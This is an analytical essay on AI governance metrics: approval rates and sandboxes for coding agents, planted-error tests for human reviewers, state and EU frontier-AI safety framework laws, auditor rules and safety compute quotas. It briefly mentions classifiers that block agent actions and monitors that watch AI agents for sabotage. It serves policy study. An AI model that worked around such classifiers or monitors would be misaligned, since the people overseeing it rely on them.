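The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that users are fatigued. If one request in 100 were dangerous, perfectly attentive users would approve 99%. The share of dangerous requests that users approve would be a more useful figure, but it can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

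In response, Anthropic first offered a sandbox, a sealed-off area with limited access to files and the network where the agent can work without asking permission. This cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, according to its post *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic later added a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Both changes reduce the share of actions that a person approves, but they may still make the agent safer if the sandbox contains the agent and users read the few requests that remain. A regulator who tracked that share would record a decline, and a rule requiring human approval of every action would forbid both changes.

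### Time, overruling and planted errors

Three measurements can help show whether a reviewer examined a case or only signed off on it. The first is time per case, which exposed the Cigna denials. It works well for catching reviews that were too short to be real, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. It works less well as a target, because a reviewer who must spend six minutes on each file can leave it open without reading it.

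The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is harder to interpret. If they never overrule it, either the software is always right or nobody is checking. A regulator that sets a minimum rate gives reviewers a reason to reverse some decisions at random. In an invented example, three offices each handle 10,000 decisions, 500 of which the software gets wrong. Each decision is a yes or a no, so reversing a correct one creates an error.

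| Office | Review rate | Time per case | Decisions overruled | Planted errors caught | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 2 seconds | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Leaves files open and reverses every twentieth decision | 100% | 6 minutes | 500 | 5% | 950 |
| Reads the files | 100% | 6 minutes | 495 | 80% | 195 |

The second office corrects 25 of the software's errors by luck and reverses 475 correct decisions, which makes it worse than the office that signs everything. Review time and overruling rate cannot distinguish it from the third office, which corrects 400 errors and reverses 95 correct decisions. The only measurement taken during the review that distinguishes them is the planted-error test, in which a supervisor slips in cases where the software's recommendation is known to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has long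 used such tests. Some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real bags and record whether the screener notices.

A planted-error test can also estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose a supervisor mixes 200 planted errors into 10,000 real decisions, and reviewers catch 60 of the planted errors, or 30%. They also correctly overrule 120 recommendations in the real decisions. If they catch real errors at the same 30% rate, there were about 400 real errors, and 280 got through. With 200 planted errors, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%, which puts the total number of real errors between roughly 330 and 500. With only 20 planted errors, of which reviewers caught six, the detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, so a test that small provides little information about a single reviewer.

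Planting known errors among AI decisions gives a good estimate of how often reviewers catch real errors only if the planted ones are as hard to spot. A company that writes its own test has a reason to make them easy, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Old decisions that an appeal or an outside reviewer has overturned would make better test cases, because the software and its reviewers really did get them wrong. Supervisors would have to withdraw every planted decision before anyone acted on it. The test also takes staff time, and a company that measures its reviewers honestly will look worse than one that reports only the share of decisions reviewed.

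### Responsibility and appeal

A person who signs decisions may be useful even without catching many errors, because a decision is easier for a patient to contest when it has someone's name on it. Van Terheyden's denial letter had a medical director's signature. He appealed, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone looking at them again. Appeals are even rarer across American health insurance. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

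According to a House committee chair cited by ProPublica, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older patients, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. These refusals did not go through PxDx, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 80% is not a reliable estimate of how often Cigna's doctors are wrong. An outside reviewer could estimate that rate by re-examining a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

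The argument about responsibility is weak for the individual doctor but stronger for the company. A director who signs 121,000 denials in two months cannot meaningfully answer for them, and it would be unfair to blame that director and not the people who designed the process. But the promise that a medical director would decide gave the California patients a claim that survived Cigna's motion to dismiss, so the review requirement had a legal effect that the review rate did not measure. Three years after the patients sued, the court had still not decided whether their case could proceed as a class action.

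## Published safety frameworks and audits of whether companies follow them

New laws on the most capable AI models rely on companies' promises, as does the California patients' case against Cigna. The laws require developers of these models to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Because each developer writes its own framework, it can improve its compliance record either by keeping more of its promises or by making fewer.

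### Rules that make a company write its own plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish management-based rules from rules that prescribe a technology and rules that set a result. Under a management-based food safety rule, for example, a processing plant must work out where contamination could enter, choose a control for each point and keep records of its checks. Coglianese and Lazer think such rules suit problems where companies differ too much for one prescribed method and regulators can't easily measure results.

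Frontier AI fits that description because methods of testing models change quickly and the American laws are meant to prevent disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. These disasters are too rare to rank developers by how many they cause.

Requiring companies to plan can improve results. Lori Bennear (2007) compared American factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in other states. The factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more, though the effect lasted only about six years. Bennear could measure this only because federal law already required factories to report how many pounds of each chemical they released, whereas frontier AI developers report no equivalent figure.

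### What the laws and the EU code require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

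The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft of the model, and risks from the developer's own use of it. The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should lie or which safeguards should follow. A developer could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them.

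Even the duty to publish added less than it seems. In the same law, the California legislature found that publishing a framework was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A count of developers with a framework would have been high from the law's first day, much as Ontario's checklist figures included work that surgical teams were already doing. The law newly requires developers to follow their frameworks and bans materially misleading statements about having done so.

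New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to write, implement and comply with a framework, as California's law does, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law and can add reporting requirements. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation.

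Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies the framework duty and also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that California's legislators added an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York's dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. It finds that the modest bills, which mirrored what companies already did, became law, while the more demanding ones failed.

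The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more in some respects. A developer's framework must be "state-of-the-art". The developer must define measurable levels of risk, justify why it considers a risk acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet its criteria. At least once a year after putting the model on the market, the developer must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives the full text, while American state laws let companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

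The code is voluntary, and a developer may show in another way that it meets the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

| Rules | What the developer must have | Who checks that it follows the framework | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework on ten topics | The attorney general can sue | January 2026 |
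| New York, RAISE Act | The same | A new state office and the attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | An auditor whom the developer hires every year | Law in force January 2027, framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A state-of-the-art framework and a yearly self-assessment | The developer, then the AI Office | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

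The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the text of the law. The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Sixteen promises out of twenty

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains 20 promises, such as testing every new model for help with biological weapons or limiting which employees can copy a model. An auditor finds that the developer kept 16 of them, a compliance rate of 80%. The developer can reach 100% in several ways.

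| What the developer does next | Promises | Kept | Compliance rate | Original 20 measures in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 16 | 80% | 16 |
| Starts doing the four it missed | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Deletes the four it missed | 16 | 16 | 100% | 16 |
| Adds "where appropriate" to the four it missed | 20 | 20 | 100% | 16 |
| Keeps only ten promises and drops six measures | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

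In the last row, the developer has become less careful, yet its compliance rate has risen by 20 points. The rate can also fall when a developer becomes more careful. If the developer added five new promises and kept two of them, it would have 18 measures in place instead of 16, but its rate would fall to 18 of 25, or 72%. A compliance rate based on a company's own promises therefore rewards companies for promising less. Under New York's hiring law, employers can avoid being counted by describing their software differently, whereas an AI developer is still counted but can change the list of promises it is measured against.

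California, New York and Illinois allow a developer to change its published safety framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The text of California's SB 53 and of the Illinois act does not require the justification to be a good one or the new version to be as strict as the old.

Whether an audit finds a breach can depend on when the developer edits its framework. If the developer breaks a promise in March and deletes it in June, a careful auditor who covers the whole year should still report the breach, although the next year's audit will be clean. If the developer foresees the problem and deletes the promise in February, there is no breach to report.

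The Illinois audit also reduces a detailed record to a short verdict. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework section and explain any material deviations. That section does not define substantial compliance, so one auditor might pass a developer that kept 16 of its 20 promises, while another might require 19. If five developers each kept 80% of their promises and their auditors passed them all, a state official could announce 100% compliance. The auditors' explanations of the deviations would be more useful than that figure, unless the developers redacted them.

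Stricter enforcement gives companies more reason to delete promises from their safety frameworks. Under New York's law, a company can be penalized up to $3 million for breaking a promise but faces no penalty for leaving it out. The penalty is small for these companies ($1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer the law could cover), but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more. Lawyers reviewing a draft framework therefore have good reason to replace "will" with "may".

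Some deletions are justified, since a test that was useful in 2024 may be useless for a 2026 model, and a framework that never changed would soon be obsolete. The EU code requires updates and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed, which at least makes it possible to tell whether a test was replaced or abandoned.

### Revisions that companies have made

The best-known revision is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, published in 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

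Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also thought a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic commits to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic intends to grade its own progress towards them in public.

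The argument about competitors is serious, and a company that no longer intends to keep a pledge should say so. But when a measure moves from the commitments to the recommendations, compliance rates no longer count it, whatever the company's motive. Outsiders could in principle have caught Anthropic breaking the old pledge. A breach of the new version would be harder to prove, because they would first have to settle whether Anthropic's lead over a competitor was significant. The risk reports may tell the public more about actual danger than the old pledge did, but a count of kept promises would not reflect that gain or the loss of a pledge that was easier to check.

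This does not quite match the deletion in the table, because there is no public evidence that Anthropic was about to break the pledge. A smaller change in May 2025 comes closer. Shortly before Anthropic first applied a stricter security level to a new model, it narrowed that level so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with advanced means of stealing the model. Anthropic made the change publicly, and narrowing a standard is more honest than falsely claiming to meet it. Still, Anthropic could report meeting the standard partly because it had become easier to meet.

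OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception makes the framework easier to comply with.

A developer can also reinterpret a promise without editing it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. An auditor would have to choose between the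 two readings, and OpenAI would have an advantage in arguing for its own because it wrote the framework.

### Whether the law requires good promises

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, attributes all this to a gap in the law. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in the summer of 2026, ARI claims that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years.

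ARI is right about the three American state laws. A developer can satisfy them with a weak framework, as long as it covers the ten topics and the developer follows it. The EU code is a partial exception, because it requires appropriate safeguards and a framework at least as good as the state of the art. However, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first assessment of its own framework. Whether the framework has to be adequate in practice depends on how strongly the AI Office challenges these judgments, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules only since August 2026.

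In August ARI published a fuller proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which separates compliance assurance (whether the developer follows its framework) from adequacy assurance (whether the framework meets minimum federal standards). A compliance rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Under the proposal, private auditors could eventually help with compliance, but the government could never delegate judgments about adequacy. The regulator would revise the standards periodically, and no revision could lower the level of safety they guarantee.

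Such a floor would stop the simplest kind of inflation. Suppose the federal standards required 18 of the 20 measures in the example. A developer that deleted four promises would have at most 16 left, so it would lack at least two required measures. It could still score 16 out of 16 for compliance, but it would fail the adequacy test.

ARI's floor might also discourage ambitious commitments, because ARI wants the regulator to draw on developers' published commitments when it sets the next floor. A developer that expects its voluntary promise to become compulsory may not make it, unless it wants to burden its rivals. A floor can also keep an ineffective measure in place, though ARI would let technical standards loosen when safety science permits, as long as the public is no less protected.

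Defenders of the state laws reply that disclosure exposes weak promises. Before SB 53, developers did not have to publish a framework. Now journalists, rivals and researchers can compare the texts line by line, and the Midas Project's complaint shows that at least one outside group reads them. These readers are better placed to spot problems than job applicants in New York, who seldom knew that a hiring tool had scored them. But disclosure only identifies a weak promise. Customers or investors must still care enough to act on it, and none of the public revisions described above seems to have cost the company much business.

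The other reply is that standards need a record to build on. Regulators who tried to write detailed safety rules in 2023 would have had little idea what to include. CSIS describes the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law, and ARI itself concedes that the state laws "were necessary steps". On this view, the frameworks are most useful as evidence for later standards, since several years of them could reveal which tests find problems and which safeguards companies abandon. That is plausible if the old versions and the reasons for changing them stay public, but the argument weakens each year that nobody uses the record to write standards. This view also suggests that a regulator should worry less about a framework's compliance rate than about what developers learned while trying to comply.

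There is also a practical objection to requiring adequacy now. At a hearing in May 2026 on the Illinois bill, a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran the test it promised, but there is no agreed method for deciding whether the test was good enough to prevent a catastrophe. If adequacy is too subjective to audit, a clean compliance audit provides little reassurance about catastrophic risk.

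### Who may audit, and what they may see

The Illinois law sets few qualifications for auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with" people who understand frontier model safety. Under a literal reading, an accounting firm that had hired suitable consultants for earlier work could qualify without employing any specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do when they buy security certification.

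James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, point out that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the supply of auditors is persuasive. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated rules and can hire people who understand frontier models, but they would have to build that expertise into an auditing method that meets professional standards and independence rules. Specialist evaluators have the expertise but usually test models instead of auditing companies, and many have research relationships with developers that may compromise their independence.

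California now regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which a law-firm summary on Mondaq describes as the country's first regulatory framework for AI auditors. Under AB 1405, from 2029 only auditors registered with the state may sell audits of AI controls that California law requires. To register, an auditor must submit its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

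Registration mostly shows that an auditor has filed the right papers. Since unregistered auditors can't legally operate, the share of auditors on the register will reach 100% almost by definition. The rules on independence are more valuable, as is the requirement that each report include its limitations, the fixes it calls for and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The state can also investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

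SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. To earn it, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. A developer that commissions such an audit gains some legal advantage, because the audit is relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from its model. The law also requires the state to reduce duplicate work by accepting earlier assessments that meet similar requirements. According to Mondaq, these could include ISO 42001 and SOC 2 reports, after a check for gaps. This saves money, but if the check is cursory, a cheap security report could become part of the evidence that a model is safe.

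After the laws passed, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought much of the work forward. By 16 November 2026, state officials must advise him on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and having them independently check the companies' frameworks and risk assessments.

Brundage and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on frontier auditing proposed the four assurance levels, want auditors to see information that companies don't publish, including the inner workings of models, training methods, the allocation of computing power, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. If a framework promises resources for safety, an auditor with access to the computing records could compare the promise with what the safety team received. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, because a model can do harm before release.

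These proposals would remove several ways for a company to pass an audit easily. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's, and would judge the company against industry best practice and regulations as well as its own policies. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions change, so a company could not rely on last year's clean report after retraining its model. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

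The Illinois law already meets part of this standard. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits are reasonable for files that could help a thief steal a model, but they make it harder for another auditor to check the work later. The law differs more from the standard in what the auditor checks, which is whether the developer met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. A company can therefore pass even if its framework falls far below the best in the industry.

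Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier AI start at the lowest assurance level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, and that the leading companies aim for the next level in the near term. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on the developer's word. If Illinois audits begin at that level in 2028, an auditor could more easily confirm that a test report exists than that the company gave its testers enough time.

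### Two scorecards

Researchers at Stanford and other universities also grade developers, independently of legal audits. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

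The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies since 2024, so the 18-point fall doesn't measure a change in conduct alone. The index is designed to measure disclosure, and a developer could earn a point for publishing the results of a safety test that its model failed. Although the index measures transparency well, a buyer who took IBM's 95 as a safety score would be misusing it.

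The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, tries to judge safety itself in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on evidence in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

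Some of this index's indicators depend on documents, such as whether a company has published a framework or a whistleblower policy. Others depend on how the company's models behave, such as how they perform on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of harmful or tricky requests. Expert graders can give an empty document less credit than a simple count would. But a company can still improve some of its marks by publishing more, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois will make some of those publications compulsory.

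A combined score can hide that kind of improvement. In a hypothetical index with 30 indicators about documents and 10 about behaviour, a company that meets 15 of the first and 5 of the second scores 20 out of 40, or 50%. If new laws then require it to publish six more documents, its score rises to 26, or 65%. Separate scores would show documents rising from 50% to 70% and behaviour staying at 50%. A company can also raise its behaviour score by training a model to do well on a familiar benchmark, but this at least requires changing the model, while it could earn the six document points by updating its website.

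## Quotas for safety spending

Some researchers want rules that reserve a share of an AI developer's budget or computing power (compute) for safety, partly because compute costs money, while a developer can earn points for safety documents by updating its website. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would make American developers devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research and at least 70% to serving customers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, would steer resources towards safety research or wider use of AI only once automated AI research passes a risk threshold.

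These percentages have different denominators. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Safety's 5% of all compute is 9% of research compute. If this developer gave safety a third of its research compute and kept the customer share at 45%, safety would have about 18% of the total. The AI Futures Project's minimums would give safety 25% of the total and leave only 5% for capability research, so safety would have five-sixths of research compute.

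### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said the team never received anything close to 20%. The company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left.

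The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI might have claimed to be keeping it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. Over four years, the team would get 80,000 chip-years at 20% a year but only 20,000 at 5%.

The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's stock of chips doubled every year, even the generous 20,000 chips would be 2.5% of the stock after three years. (The AI Futures Project's minimum avoids this problem because it applies to whatever compute a developer currently has.)

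Even the intended recipient of the compute was open to dispute. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety and denied having promised it to the Superalignment team. If safety work anywhere in the company counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could include the testing it does before each product release.

### Work that serves safety and capability at once

An auditor can count processors and hours fairly easily, but deciding which of those hours were for safety is much harder. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. A method that catches mistakes in a model's code serves both purposes too. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with product improvement, and thinks a regulator would find the two very difficult to separate because the company knows far more about its own work.

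Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to work that only improves safety, 30 to mixed work and 64 to work that only improves capability. The 6 is realistic, since Gan cites a figure from Anthropic of about 6% of research compute for safety, measured in one week of 2026. The developer's safety share is 6% if it leaves out the mixed work, 21% if it counts half of it and 36% if it counts all of it. It could therefore meet a quota of one third by counting all the mixed work as safety, without changing any experiments, and it could defend every entry in its accounts.

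The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether a developer has published its safety research, instead of judging what the research was for. A developer would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that hid capability research in the quota would fund all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum share of compute would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and would rise to about 25% if the arrangement worked. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

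The publication requirement discourages relabelling, but it also changes which safety work companies do. The proposal concedes that a company might keep its most advanced models and code out of published experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to those models. It is also unclear how the rule would treat monitoring. A model that watches a company's AI agents for signs of sabotage uses a lot of compute, but it produces alarms and logs, which the company can hardly publish. The proposal's alternative is to let auditors judge whether work is safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights, but this brings back the problem of separating safety research from capability research.

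### A research threshold in China

Tax authorities faced the same problem long before AI regulators did. China's InnoCom programme cuts the income tax rate to 15% for companies that spend a large enough share of their sales revenue on research and development. The standard rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33% until 2008 and 25% after that. From 2008, the threshold was 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones, and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million). The programme rewards spending rather than requiring it, but it works like a quota because a large company that spends 2.9% gets no tax cut.

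Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies crowded just above the share of sales they had to spend on research to get a tax break, which was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Without the tax break, the number of companies should fall smoothly as the research share rises. No group crowded at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which had other tax breaks until 2008, began to crowd at 3% only after losing them.

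The researchers estimated what companies near each threshold would have reported without the programme by fitting a smooth curve to the companies far from the threshold. In 2011, reported research spending was 25% higher than this estimate for large companies, 17% higher for medium-sized ones and 10% higher for small ones.

Some of that increase was relabelling. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment. These other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, more than a quarter of the research spending that the programme required of them. The researchers acknowledge that the drop could also mean that companies cut travel to pay for engineers, or that they had undercounted their research before. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimate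 that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. At that rate, a company that reports 30 million yuan in research spends about 22.7 million.

So about three-quarters of the reported figure was real. The model also implies that doubling a company's real research would raise its productivity by 9%. A government that relies only on the reported figures would underestimate what research achieves, because some of the spending it counts never took place.

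The companies relabelled spending even though they had to apply for the tax break and pass a special audit, and invoices from suppliers made it hard to invent purchases. An AI developer's own data centre produces no invoices that show what an experiment was for. Safety work is also harder to distinguish from capability work than research is from travel. A quota for safety compute would therefore probably lead to at least as much relabelling, unless auditors could look much more closely. Closer audits may be feasible because there are few frontier developers. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a threshold worked better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was easy, because the government could concentrate its audits on fewer companies. A lower threshold or a larger tax cut attracted companies with stronger motives to relabel.

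### India's 2% rule

Since the financial year ending in March 2015, India's Companies Act of 2013 has required some companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education, health or the environment, or explain why they spent less. The rule covers companies with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), as well as those with very high sales or net worth.

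*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared companies covered by the rule with companies that were not, using data on nearly 4,000 firms from 2012 to 2015. The share of covered companies that spent anything on social causes rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Average spending rose by about 6 million rupees, or 9% of what a company that already reported such spending typically gave. Some of the rise may be better reporting, because most companies could choose whether to report this spending before 2015 and the paper counted missing figures as zero. However, the estimate held up when the paper used only companies that had reported figures.

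The data are better for India's 100 largest listed companies, because the securities regulator had required them to disclose their spending the year before. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable ones.

| Companies, by spending before the rule | Number | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
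| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

The ten most generous companies cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which cancelled 40% of the 8.5 billion rupee increase from the 45 companies that had given less. Total spending still rose by about 5 billion rupees, or 16%.

With 55 companies and no comparison group, the decline among the ten could be chance, since companies that spend an unusually large amount one year often spend less the next. The researchers tested for this among the 45 lower spenders. If spending were just returning to its usual level of around 1% of profit, companies between 1% and 2% should have cut back, but they raised their spending by about 0.4 percentage points. Companies also clustered at exactly 2%, which ordinary fluctuation can't easily explain.

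The cuts may have happened because generous companies had been spending to earn a good reputation. Suppose these companies spent 4% and the others nothing. Once the law raises the others to 2%, a generous company might have to spend 8% to stand out as much as before, and may decide this isn't worth the money. Companies may also have come to see 2% as a natural stopping point. Dharmapala and Khanna mention an American parallel from 1993, when Congress limited the tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million and some companies that had been paying less raised their chief executives' salaries to that amount.

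The cost fell partly on shareholders. When the government announced a compulsory version of the rule in August 2010, the share prices of companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3% relative to those just below it, although the estimate is only marginally significant. The proportion of companies that advertised also fell among those covered by the rule, which suggests that some replaced advertising with the required spending as a way to buy goodwill. The estimate for smaller companies was similar but not statistically significant.

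India's rule also let companies comply without spending the required 2%, as long as they explained why. Among 53 large companies with usable data, about a third spent 2% or more in the first year, and virtually all the others gave an explanation. Most explanations were brief and unconvincing. A regulator could have reported almost complete compliance although about two-thirds of the companies had missed the target.

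The government tried to prevent relabelling by not counting spending that a company would have made in the normal course of business. *A new era for social responsibility?*, a 2015 column in *SciDev.Net*, warned that companies might drop existing schemes that also benefited them, since these no longer counted. This was only a prediction, but a safety quota that excluded all work with commercial value would create the same incentive and would discourage the safety work that developers are most willing to do.

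### What a quota displaces

The standard explanation of this kind of displacement comes from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on anything the test does not cover, such as encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech. The stronger the reward for the measured task, the less effort the other tasks get, so the school may do better to pay a flat salary and rely on the teacher's own wish to do the job well.

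A company under a spending quota is in the teacher's position. Let *c* be the units that it spends on safety work that the rule counts and *u* the units that it spends on safety work that the rule does not count. If each counted unit provides *a* units of protection and each uncounted unit provides *b*, total protection is

*P* = *ac* + *bu*.

If the total budget is fixed, moving money from safety work that doesn't count toward the quota to work that does reduces protection whenever the uncounted work is more effective per unit spent. This may often be the case, because counted work has to be easy to recognise from outside. A published study is easy to count, whereas an engineer's decision to tighten access to a model's files may not appear in any safety budget.

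In this invented example, a company spends 10 units on counted work, which gives 1 unit of protection per unit spent (*a* = 1), and 60 on uncounted work, which gives 2 (*b* = 2). Its total protection is 10 + 120, or 130. A new rule then requires it to spend 30 units on counted work.

| What the company does | Counted | Uncounted | Total budget | Counted share | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
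| Before the quota | 10 | 60 | 70 | 14% | 130 |
| Relabels 20 units of uncounted work | 30 | 40 | 70 | 43% | 130 |
| Moves 20 units to counted work | 30 | 40 | 70 | 43% | 110 |
| Moves 10 units and adds 10 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 38% | 130 |
| Adds 20 units | 30 | 60 | 90 | 33% | 150 |

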